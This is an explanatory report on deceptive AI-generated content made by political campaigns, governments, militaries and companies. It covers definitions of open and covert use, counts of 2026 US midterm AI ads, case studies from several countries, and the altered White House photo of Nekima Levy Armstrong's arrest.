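# Campaigns, Governments, Militaries and Companies as Makers of Deceptive AI Content

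## What counts as deceptive AI content from a legitimate institution

Political parties, governments, armies, companies and universities now publish text, images, audio and video made with generative AI, software that produces such material on request. Most of it is routine, but some shows events that never happened or is attributed to people who do not exist.

Suppose an anonymous account and a ministry's official account post the same fabricated image of a protester setting fire to a clinic. The ministry has more followers, journalists report what it posts, and many viewers will assume that somebody checked the picture first. The ministry is also easier for voters and courts to hold accountable, because they can identify it, while the anonymous poster can delete the account and open another. But officials often have legal immunities that a private poster lacks, and some platforms have a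 public-interest exception, which allows rule-breaking content to stay up because of who posted it or its news value.

A legitimate institution is a body with recognised legal or public standing, such as a party, ministry, army, company or university. An army that runs fake accounts is still a legitimate institution, because the term describes its standing rather than its conduct. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI, and a deepfake is realistic synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event. Persuasive AI need not depict anything, and covers AI systems, usually chatbots or automated accounts, that an operator uses to change what people believe or do.

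Most of the confusion over what counts as deceptive AI content comes from the word "deepfake". *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) lists published uses of it that range from non-consensual pictures of a person to everything anyone makes with generative AI. As a result, trackers of AI incidents mix consensual and harmless items with malicious ones. Newer terms can be even broader. *'Slopaganda' and its potential to upend elections on a knife edge* (Skelly, 2025) defines slopaganda as AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends, which doesn't require that anyone mistake it for real. A policy against deepfakes has to be clear about which content qualifies, as CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* points out. Nearly half of US states restrict "materially deceptive" AI content in elections, but *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political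 Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) notes that, because of a lack of litigation, no precedent settles which uses those laws cover.

### Two questions, four cases

Arguments about institutional AI content often confuse whether the institution hides that it is the source with whether a reasonable viewer would think the content is real. For example, if a critic complains that a ministry faked a picture, a spokesman who replies that the ministry posted it under its own name hasn't addressed the complaint.

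Use is open when the institution publishes the content under its own name, and covert when it hides that it is the source, for example behind invented people. The US Joint Chiefs' 1987 dictionary, which Psywarrior's *Glossary Department of Defense Military and Associated Terms* reproduces, also defines a covert operation as one that conceals its sponsor. A clandestine operation conceals its own existence, so a campaign that millions of people see can still be covert.

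| Case | What a reasonable viewer gets wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Open and obvious | Nothing | A party posts a cartoon of its opponent as the captain of a sinking ship. |
| Open and realistic | What happened | A ministry's official page shows a lifelike crowd cheering a minister who spoke to an empty square. |
| Covert and fabricated | What happened, and who is speaking | An army runs the account of a made-up nurse who "films" an atrocity that never took place. |
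| Covert but accurate | Who is speaking | A drinks company runs chatbot "parents" who post correct figures on a rival's sugar content. |

Some cases don't fit the grid exactly. For example, a party might secretly pay for an anonymous page of obvious cartoons. This is closest to the last row, because readers are wrong only about who is behind the page.

The second question also depends on the viewer. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic arrest photo, altered to make the woman in it appear to cry. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that people who are "terminally online" would recognise such an image as a meme at once. He said their grandparents might not understand it but, because it looks real, would ask their children or grandchildren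 about it. By his account, the same picture is open and obvious to some viewers and, at least until somebody explains it, open and realistic to others. The sensible test is how the post would appear to the ordinary people it is likely to reach, including those who do not know the meme.

Daepp and colleagues classify the same content differently, and the two schemes are easy to confuse. They ask whether the use of *AI* is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks its subject, regardless of who posted it. They reserve "deepfake" for hidden attacks. Their most useful category for institutions is the "auth fake", a serious AI portrayal that its subject authorised, such as the speeches that Indian campaigns dubbed into languages other than the candidate's own. Authorisation means the candidate has no complaint, but a voter can still be misled into believing that the candidate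 speaks the language, so an unlabelled auth fake on a campaign's own page still counts as open and realistic.

### Satire, dramatisation and selective editing

Effective satire is open and obvious. Daepp and colleagues describe a video that put the faces of two Indian opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene in which the actors bemoan their many failures. Viewers were not meant to believe it was real. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant in India, told them of making one candidate's image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was fake, and felt that the message still got through. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a campaign gives up little by making its fakes obvious.

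Whether an altered image counts as satire depends on what viewers can tell from the image, not on how a press office describes it afterwards. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the word "meme" looked like an attempt to present the altered arrest photo as a joke and so shield the White House from criticism.

A dramatisation looks realistic, but its maker declares that it is artificial. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, suggest that a democracy might use labelled deepfakes to combine scattered accounts of a reported genocide and show vividly what witnesses describe. Without a disclaimer, a notice telling the audience that the content involves AI, the same film would be fabricated evidence of a crime. Anyone can remove the notice by cropping or re-recording the film. Provenance data, information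 attached to a file that records how it was made and edited, helps only viewers whose software displays it.

Selective editing is hard to classify. An official who trims a genuine clip so that a speaker's denial sounds like a confession can mislead viewers as badly as a deepfake, but has not made synthetic media. If the official uses AI to remove a crowd from a square or redden a face, the clip counts as deceptive AI content. Sharpening a blurred photo with AI does not count, as long as it doesn't change what a viewer would believe happened. This distinction is somewhat arbitrary from the audience's point of view, and any count of deceptive AI content will miss a lot of other deceptive content.

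### White, grey and black propaganda

Scholars classified propaganda as white, grey or black long before AI, but they disagree on what the colours mean. *Types of propaganda*, Kenneth Osgood's encyclopaedia entry from American Foreign Relations, defines them by attribution alone. White propaganda is attributed to its real sponsor, grey propaganda to nobody, and black propaganda to somebody else, usually an enemy whom the sponsor hopes to embarrass. Sponsors hide their role because avowed propaganda from a foreign government might convince few people, while the same ideas from an apparently neutral outlet would persuade more.

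Jowett and O'Donnell, in *What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?*, add accuracy to the test. For them, white propaganda is correctly signed and tends to be accurate, black propaganda combines a concealed or false source with lies, and grey falls somewhere between. In 1961 the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, denied any American part in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which the CIA had backed. Because the broadcaster made this false statement under its own name, it is white propaganda if judged by attribution alone, but grey by Jowett and O'Donnell's definition. The same is true of a realistic fake that a ministry posts on its own page.

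Even the two-part test is hard to apply in some cases. Jowett and O'Donnell's examples of grey propaganda include Radio Free Europe, which the CIA financed and controlled while denying any connection. To maintain that pretence, the station asked the American public for "truth dollars". Yet Jowett and O'Donnell say the source was correctly identified in each of their examples. The station did broadcast under its own name, but the CIA hid its involvement. This is a good reason to ask about source and content separately rather than classify propaganda by colour.

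History shows that covert propaganda has never been limited to rogues and dictatorships. According to Jowett and O'Donnell, British intelligence ran an office in New York in the two years before Pearl Harbor that tried to bring the United States into the war. It subsidised a radio station, WRUL, whose rules allowed only material that had already appeared in the American press. So the office planted its stories in friendly newspapers and then quoted the newspapers on air.

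### What AI changes

That operation needed writers, obliging editors and a radio station. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) describes how these may be replaced by one operator with thousands of AI "voices" that talk like locals, coordinate in real time and adjust to replies. The article summarises *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which warns about what the technology makes possible but does not count such operations.

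Fieldwork gives a more modest picture. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, around the 2024 elections there. Indian operators still paid people to post because labour was cheap, but used ChatGPT to vary the captions so that fact-checkers would not notice repeated text. In Taiwan, clumsy conversion from the mainland's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones had long exposed influence operations, and AI helps them avoid such errors. Speed also mattered. After a government alert mistranslated a satellite flyover as a missile launch, bursts of AI-varied posts appeared while people were still working out what had happened.

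Realism ranks lower on their list than one might expect, because ordinary editing could often produce a convincing fake already. But the interviews ended in June 2024, and video generators and AI agents have improved greatly since then. The finding that people still did the posting may no longer hold.

For institutions, needing fewer people to make deceptive content may matter more than being able to make better pictures, because any accomplice can refuse or talk to a journalist. Several founders of Indian AI start-ups told Daepp and colleagues that they had turned down "unethical" requests, mainly for fear of the law. A party or ministry that can do the work in-house with a general-purpose model no longer has to ask such firms. The remaining safeguards are the AI company's usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models, and its enforcement of that policy. Judging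 whether these are enough requires a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what means, and which safeguards would stop them.

### Three views of institutional deception

On one view, open use of AI is ordinary political speech. Parties have always exaggerated with posters, actors and ominous music, and voters can blame whoever signed the message. Scholars cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues complain that reporting on AI in elections focuses on deepfakes and neglects routine uses such as drafting text. The Indian interviews also support this view. Creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the AI obvious to protect themselves from lawsuits and embarrassment. This is convincing for cartoons but much less so for realistic content, where the signature shows who is speaking but not that the event is invented. The view holds only if few viewers are misled,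 or if those who mislead them face consequences.

Others argue that deception is worse when it comes from a legitimate institution. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that government has a responsibility to provide information people can trust. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA added that when a government posts fakes, it gives other people in power permission to post their own. Byman and colleagues worry that if a government's fake aimed at a foreign dictator is exposed, people at home might trust its advice on vaccines less. They also fear a larger liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake.

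Daepp and colleagues found that legal fears and concern for reputation restrained people with traceable identities far more than anonymous ones. An institution's standing could therefore make each deception worse but also make deceptions rarer. One would need to know how much rarer before deciding whom to worry about.

The last view is that some institutions may deceive for some purposes, above all armies in war. In the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett argue that a faked message from an enemy commander that sends supplies to the wrong place is a lawful ruse. But a faked surrender that lures troops into an ambush is perfidy, which the law forbids because it exploits protections the law grants. The Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* likewise treats ruses as a method of war states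 have long accepted.

This permission has limits, most of which concern the audience. Jensen and Crockett think deepfakes that deceive civilians are likely to be unlawful. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), American doctrine barred psychological operations units from targeting US citizens anywhere and under any circumstances, yet let them "inform" the public at home during disaster relief. The Federation called this a near contradiction.

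The case is weaker outside the battlefield. *Government Use of Deepfakes*, by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, advises democracies against deepfakes in general but allows rare exceptions, which officials should weigh by seven factors, including audience size and the chance of someone tracing the fake to its maker. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* describes one possible exception, a video of a Russian general voicing disloyalty, planted for Vladimir Putin on the eve of an invasion. Brookings proposes a code of conduct and a formal review across government agencies. These schemes depend on officials judging in advance who will see a fake and how long it will pass as real. Byman and colleagues expect the public will usually find out eventually, through fact-checkers, better detection software, or a leak by an agency proud of its work.

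## Candidates and parties: ad counts and documented cases

Election campaigns in the United States leave better records of their AI use than ministries or armies do, because commercial firms track what campaigns pay to air their ads. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group led by political scientists, used such records to publish its first count of ads made with AI in that year's midterm campaign. It published larger counts in September and October. The counts cover any ad that was even partly generated or enhanced with AI, so they include harmless cartoons and stock footage as well as deepfakes.

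### The American counts

| Date | Ads | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The spending column shows what AdImpact, an ad-tracking company, estimates sponsors paid to run the ads on television, streaming services and websites. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project had found less than $50,000 in spending for the 2024 elections.

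The totals rose steeply between September and October, by 56 ads and about $57 million in just over five weeks. Growth over the summer is harder to interpret. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) relied mostly on news stories and disclaimers because its own coders had only just started work. By its September update, it was also including ads that its coders had flagged and its team had confirmed. Some of the 131 ads added over the summer may therefore have already been on air in May. But more thorough searching wasn't the only reason for the increase, since 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered after the beginning of April.

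Democrats used AI in more ads as the year went on, even though their share fell from 18% of 33 ads (about six) to 12% of 220 (about 26). Republican advertisers' use grew faster, and by October they accounted for 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that Republican voters have a more favourable view of AI and so are less likely to object to such ads. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) adds that Democrats lagged partly because many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

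After the election, a higher total of $187 million began to circulate. Deck (2026) credits it to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab. Deck doesn't identify who did the counting, and the item's link is broken. The original is probably another Wesleyan count, because Deck puts the sum at more than 3,000 times that of 2024, which fits a baseline of just under $50,000. However, the Wesleyan Media Project's list of releases (2026) shows no AI count after the October one, and its newest entry is dated October 30.

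The sum is plausible. It implies about $50 million in spending between October 11 and the vote on November 3, or roughly $15 million a week, up from about $11 million a week over the previous five weeks. Political advertising usually peaks just before a vote. The item's other figure, that 90% of the *ads* came from Republican-affiliated groups, looks wrong. Their share was 81% in October, and even if every later ad was Republican, the total would have had to grow from 220 to about 400 for that share to reach 90%. The Republican share of *spending* was already 88%, so the 90% is more likely a share of spending. Until the underlying count is found, $137 million is the safer figure to cite.

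Each figure is a small part of American political advertising. Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026) quotes CNBC's figure of $12.06 billion for all political ad spending in the 2025–26 elections. $187 million is about 1.6% of that total.

### What the disclaimer figures leave out

In September, 69% of the identified ads had no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, or about $62 million of just under $80 million. Less than $18 million went to ads that disclosed their use of AI. If spending is a rough guide to how often an ad ran, ads without a disclaimer made up more than 69% of the ads viewers saw.

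Most of these ads were legal, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI use and state rules vary. A missing disclaimer also doesn't show that an ad deceived anyone, since the campaign may have used AI only for something obviously unreal, such as a drawing of a dragon.

The way the project finds ads affects these percentages. Its researchers search for disclaimers, follow news reports and check the visuals of ads they track. Searching for disclaimers finds almost every ad that has one, but an ad without one is counted only if a reporter or coder notices something odd. Suppose campaigns ran 100 AI ads with disclaimers and 900 without, and the researchers found all of the former but only a quarter (225) of the latter. Disclaimers would appear on 31% of the 325 ads they found, when the true share was 10%. The real disclosure rate in 2026 is therefore probably lower than the published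 one. Part of the fall from 48% to 27% may also come from coders looking harder, which would mostly turn up more unlabelled ads.

News reports introduce a different bias, because reporters write about lifelike fakes of well-known politicians and seldom about a small campaign that generated a handshake scene instead of buying stock footage. Michael Franz, another co-director, said the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but misses subtler uses. The list therefore undercounts ads that use AI and probably overstates the proportion of them that attack somebody.

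This could also exaggerate the party gap, if Republicans favour deepfakes of opponents and Democrats favour synthetic backgrounds. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, described by Greenwood, also found more daily AI use among Republicans than among Democrats. In the same survey, 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least weekly, so 220 ads must be a fraction of the real number.

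### Earlier uses, 2020 to 2024

Parties were using the technology well before these counts began. In February 2020, the Delhi branch of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) altered a video of its president, Manoj Tiwari, to make him appear to speak Haryanvi, a language spoken by many voters he wanted to reach. Party staff told Vice that the altered videos had gone to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign ran "AI Yoon", an openly artificial double of the candidate that answered voters' questions.

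Attacks on opponents followed in 2023. When Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee published a video of imagined disasters in his second term, with a small notice that AI had made the images. Weeks later, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed unlabelled fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a health official many Republicans disliked, with real photographs of the two men. Nobody could mistake the committee's video for news footage because it showed the future, but the DeSantis pictures gave viewers false evidence about the past.

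The United States did not see the wave of deceptive AI content that many people expected in 2024. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, recalls the rush of new rules after New Hampshire voters received calls in a synthetic Biden voice, and concludes that AI did not define that campaign. The contrast with 2026 is a reason for caution in extrapolating from one election to the next.

### Real words in fake footage

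In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grinning and repeating "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter from Punchbowl News, but not on camera. A small label disclosed the use of AI. The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended the video by saying AI was here to stay and that campaigns should "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose".

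The NRSC used the same method in 2026 against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. In the video, a lifelike AI-generated Talarico looks into the camera and recites social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appear in the lower right-hand corner in a font that The Express Tribune (2026) describes as easy to miss. The AI-generated Talarico also says "So true. So true", seemingly as a comment on the posts.

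The best argument for such ads is that the quotation is accurate and campaigns have always put opponents' words on screen. But viewers can see that someone else selected a quotation on a card, whereas in the video the candidate himself seems to have chosen the lines recently and to enjoy saying them. A viewer who misses the label learns what the candidate once wrote but gets a false impression of how he campaigns now. These ads are open and realistic, and less deceptive than ads that also make up the words.

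### Invented words

The campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, published an ad in which a fake Talarico scrawls in a Bible with a crayon and announces that "in the beginning God was non-binary". *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that Talarico, who had tried to ban such videos as a state legislator, replied that the ads "are lying about a candidate in this race". A separate group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads with AI content mocking him, including one in which he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". The group did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

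In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff was a target twice. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* covers a 2025 video in which Ossoff appears to mock farmers and defend the shutdown. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking Ossoff's seat, made the video from Ossoff's official Senate portrait (Murphy, 2025, *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one*), a kind of public photograph that every senator has.

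Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, ran an ad in which a synthetic Governor Josh Shapiro tells viewers that the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers". He then confesses to fast-tracking data centres after receiving $5 million in contributions. The disclosure is part of the joke and is probably harder to miss than small print. It also leaves an attentive viewer unsure how to take the confession, because the character has just told the truth about the ad. Shapiro's spokesman called the ad dishonest.

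### Invented scenes

Some of the most effective-looking attacks need no speech. The Senate Leadership Fund ran a series of ads showing Ossoff having beauty treatments, to ridicule his reported spending on hair and make-up. The Fund is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate its ads with a candidate. Georgia does not require disclosure and, according to Solender, the ads contained none. Ossoff called for their removal and described them as a slippery slope "toward the destruction of truth in political debate". Viewers unaware of the report about his spending could mistake the footage for a recording, though a defender could reply that the ads illustrate a real report.

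Front Line Action, another super PAC, disclosed far more in its ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan. The ad had written and spoken notices that AI had created it "in whole or in part", but its content was also far more inflammatory. It placed El-Sayed in a made-up family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs, then at a board game with Piker and El-Sayed's half-sister, where the cards included "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

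The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in" El-Sayed's public statements and in records about him and people associated with or supporting his campaign. The second half of that defence is weak. If an associate said something offensive, a picture of the candidate playing with the words on a card makes the opinion look like his. An AI disclaimer doesn't correct that impression, because viewers can know the picture is artificial and still believe it sums up something El-Sayed said. Judging these ads by disclosure alone would rank the El-Sayed ad above the Ossoff ones, even though it seems worse.

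Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor of New York and allied super PACs disclosed AI use to varying degrees. A count of AI ads would treat two Blakeman ads the same. In one, which no voter would mistake for real, the Tooth Fairy complains that she can no longer afford her job under Governor Kathy Hochul. The other opens with text saying the campaign had asked AI for "a truthful Kathy Hochul ad", then shows Hochul at an expensive dinner and outside a police station while a man offers her crack.

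Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor, ran as an independent for mayor of New York City in 2025. During the race, his account posted an AI video in which invented criminals, including a shoplifter and a drug dealer, declared their support for his opponent Zohran Mamdani. Critics called it racist, and the campaign soon deleted it. A spokesman said that a junior staff member had posted an unfinished draft by mistake. If so, the campaign had still thought the idea worth drafting, and one person with access to the account could publish it without approval.

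### Who pays for the ads

Several of these sponsors were outside groups. In the Texas race, outside groups accounted for 82.5% of spending on all ads, AI-made or not, between September 8 and 27, while Paxton spent almost nothing, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. In Kentucky, No Going Back PAC supported the Republican congressional candidate Ralph Alvarado with ads that contained several deepfakes of his opponent, Zach Dembo. President Trump's MAGA Inc., another committee, backed the group. Dembo said he had expected lies about his record but not "about my appearance".

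These ads count as open use because they carry the group's name. But few viewers will know who is behind a name like Front Line Action, nobody can vote against it, and the candidate who benefits can say that the law forbids him to direct its ads. The argument that voters can hold an institution responsible is therefore much stronger for Paxton's Bible ad than for most ads that outside groups aired.

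### Democratic and self-promoting uses

Campaigns also use AI to flatter their own candidates. Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent in Michigan, released a video of himself as a superhero who fights crime and rescues a cat (OPB, 2026). *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-made video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, boxes Donald Trump. Cuomo's campaign produced an ad showing him driving a subway train and washing windows, to make the point that he knew which job he could do. These uses of AI are open and obvious, but disclosure laws can still apply to them. Oregon election officials had to consider whether one campaign's use of AI required a disclaimer under a 2024 law written with deepfakes in mind.

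Self-promotion can deceive when it makes more modest claims that voters may well believe, such as by showing a synthetic crowd at a rally or a candidate who seems to speak fluent Spanish. These ads show no injured opponent who might complain, and they are the kind that reporters and coders are most likely to miss. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such ads are rare.

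In the clearest Democratic example, Defend Our Courts, a PAC aligned with the party, hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that an AI system, which Convos had trained on candidate Chris Taylor's record and positions, held more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred people contacted. This kind of persuasion can be entirely honest if voters know they are talking to an AI and its answers are accurate. A count of video ads doesn't include it. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon phone voters on behalf of that party's candidates.

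This evidence does not show whether the attacks worked. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his race.

### Hungary

Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, was in government during the campaign for Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election, and it regularly used AI video against Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition Tisza party. In autumn 2025 Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (no relation), shared a synthetic video in which Magyar appeared to argue for cutting pensions. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. The method was similar to that of the American attacks, but this video came from a senior government figure and concerned a policy that would affect millions of older voters.

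The party's most disturbing video came out in February 2026. A small girl waits at a window for her father while her mother weeps, and the film then cuts to captors shooting the father, a soldier. The accompanying message called this only a nightmare for now, but one that Brussels was preparing to make real. The video fitted Fidesz's main campaign claim, that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Magyar condemned the video as manipulation.

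That film isn't a deepfake, because no real person appears in it and the message presented its events as a possible future. It could still mislead viewers who knew the soldier did not exist, because it rested on the doubtful premise that voting for the opposition would send Hungarian fathers to the front. Tisza denied any such intention. Rules that cover only impersonation would allow the film. Extending them to its premise would require officials to judge the truth of ordinary campaign claims, and a governing party could easily abuse that power.

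Friendly organisations also put out AI content. The National Resistance Movement, a pro-government campaign group, promoted AI videos ridiculing Magyar, much as super PACs do for American candidates. Such groups let a party benefit from harsher material than it might publish under its own name.

### India, the Netherlands and Argentina

Indian party branches have been less cautious than the creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed around the 2024 election. In September 2025 the BJP's branch in the state of Assam posted a video of what Assam would be like without the party, in which men in skullcaps and women in burqas fill the airport, the tea gardens and other familiar places. That month the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted a video in which Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream. Congress denied any disrespect, but a court ordered it to take the video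 down. Both branches posted the videos under their own names. The dream was clearly fiction, while the Assam video used realistic scenes to make a prediction about a religious minority.

In the Netherlands, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom secretly ran a Facebook page that presented itself as a supporters' page. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed their role before the parliamentary election of October 2025. The page had published AI images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the main left-wing alliance, including some of police taking him away. Some readers responded with threats. Wilders apologised to Timmermans, and the page disappeared. Until the newspaper identified the administrators, a researcher classifying the images would have attributed them to anonymous partisans.

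A case from Argentina shows how hard it can be to identify who made a deepfake, even when it is obvious who benefits. On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May 2025, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's leading candidate and asking supporters to vote for the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri's party complained, and the electoral court ordered the platform X to remove the video. Milei dismissed the controversy. The video served his party's interests and accounts sympathetic to him spread it, but neither fact proves that the party commissioned it. Without better evidence, it would be a mistake to classify the video confidently as either an institutional deepfake or the work of trolls.

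### What share comes from institutions?

To calculate institutions' share of deepfakes, researchers would need to count both the deepfakes that institutions made and all the deepfakes in circulation. Wesleyan's counts cover part of the first number. They include only ads with paying sponsors, so researchers can't use them to compare sponsored ads with what anonymous users post.

Incident databases include both kinds. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which collects politically important deepfakes and cruder "cheapfakes" made by ordinary editing, and records descriptive details of each. Sorting its entries by who shared them would give the institutional share of the incidents that somebody noticed, not the share of what people posted or saw.

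The institutional share could be too high or too low. A party's official post gets attention within minutes, while a fake in a family WhatsApp group may never reach a researcher, which inflates the share. Covert use lowers it, because a page like the Dutch one is counted as anonymous until somebody exposes it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A percentage of all entries would also mix campaign translations with frauds. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed *WIRED*'s list of AI uses in that year's elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them.

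*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examines the federal election using social media posts instead of news coverage. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues gathered 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and ran the images through detection software, which flagged 5.86% of election-related images as deepfakes. It flagged 8.66% of images from right-leaning accounts and 4.42% from left-leaning ones. Most of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones received only 0.12% of all views on X.

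This is much better evidence about how common deepfakes are in ordinary online discussion, and it suggests that harmful ones made up very little of what people saw there. But at such low rates, detection errors matter: if software wrongly flagged one genuine image in a hundred, those errors would account for nearly one percentage point of the 5.86%. The headline results also classify accounts by political leaning, not by whether a party runs the account or paid for the image. They therefore can't distinguish a volunteer reposting a party's deepfake from a party reposting a volunteer's. The study didn't cover television, private messages or paid advertising, where American campaigns spend most of their money.

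Counting posts can also hide differences in audience size. By October 2026, the average ad on Wesleyan's list was backed by about $620,000, enough to show many voters the same fake several times. An anonymous image may reach only a few dozen people. Institutions could therefore produce a tiny share of political deepfakes and still account for a large share of those that voters see. Testing this would require measuring sponsors and audiences for both paid ads and ordinary posts in the same election.

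## Official government accounts: posts and purchasing records

When a government posts AI content under its own name, the publisher is already known, whereas *de Volkskrant* had to unmask the publisher of the Dutch Facebook page. It is harder to find out what officials changed, which tools they used and how often they do this. Most of the evidence comes from the posts themselves and from American agencies' inventories of their AI tools.

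### The arrest photograph

On January 18, 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors was reportedly a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Four days later, federal agents arrested three of them, including Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. That morning Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photograph on X in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression as an agent led her away.

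About half an hour later, the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was now sobbing. Her skin was darker, as Blavity noted. Text on the image called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". According to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, Vice President JD Vance reposted the image.

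When CBS News asked whether the photo was altered, the press office didn't deny it and replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes a longer email, which said that the account often posts memes to communicate its message and that the pictures of ICE detainees President Trump had shown reporters that Monday "were not digitally altered".

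### How the alteration came to light

The strongest evidence came from comparing the two images, which matched in almost everything except Levy Armstrong's face. For The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), reporters ran both through image search engines. They found that Noem's version appeared first and found no copy of the crying version older than the White House post. Someone in or working for the White House therefore probably made the change, although search engines can't find files shared privately.

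Noem's staff could in principle have edited their picture, so the order of the posts doesn't prove which picture was accurate. A video that Levy Armstrong's husband recorded of the arrest helps settle this. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that it runs for more than seven minutes, covers the handcuffing and the walk to a government vehicle, and never shows her appearing to cry. It also shows an agent filming her on a phone and telling her the footage is "not going to be on Twitter".

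Detection software was much less help. SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden markers that its AI tools leave in images, at first indicated that Google's AI had manipulated the crying image. A later test classified it as authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy to The Intercept. According to Blavity, The New York Times made nearly identical versions by giving Noem's photo to two AI systems, Gemini and Grok. These versions show that the edit was easy to make, but they don't identify the tool used for the White House's version. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the image was probably edited with AI but that it wasn't clear how.

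An official account therefore almost certainly published a false picture of a real person, and somebody probably used AI to make it. Nobody outside the government knows who made or approved it. Detecting the change depended on luck, because another official, Noem, had already posted the original. NOTUS found no watermark on the altered picture and reported that the change was apparent only beside the other version. Without Noem's post, reporters would have had the husband's video but no matching photograph for comparison.

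### What it meant for a defendant

Levy Armstrong was facing federal charges when the White House posted the image. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that the government was prejudicing potential jurors by posting a fictitious picture. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer with no stated role in the case, told The Intercept that the picture made her look weak and scared, which some people might take as a sign of guilt. He said he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution, because the White House has influence over the attorney general.

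Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer who saw the prosecution itself as the outrage, expected much less to come of the image. He told The Intercept that he would work to prevent a repeat, but that no judge would dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty over it.

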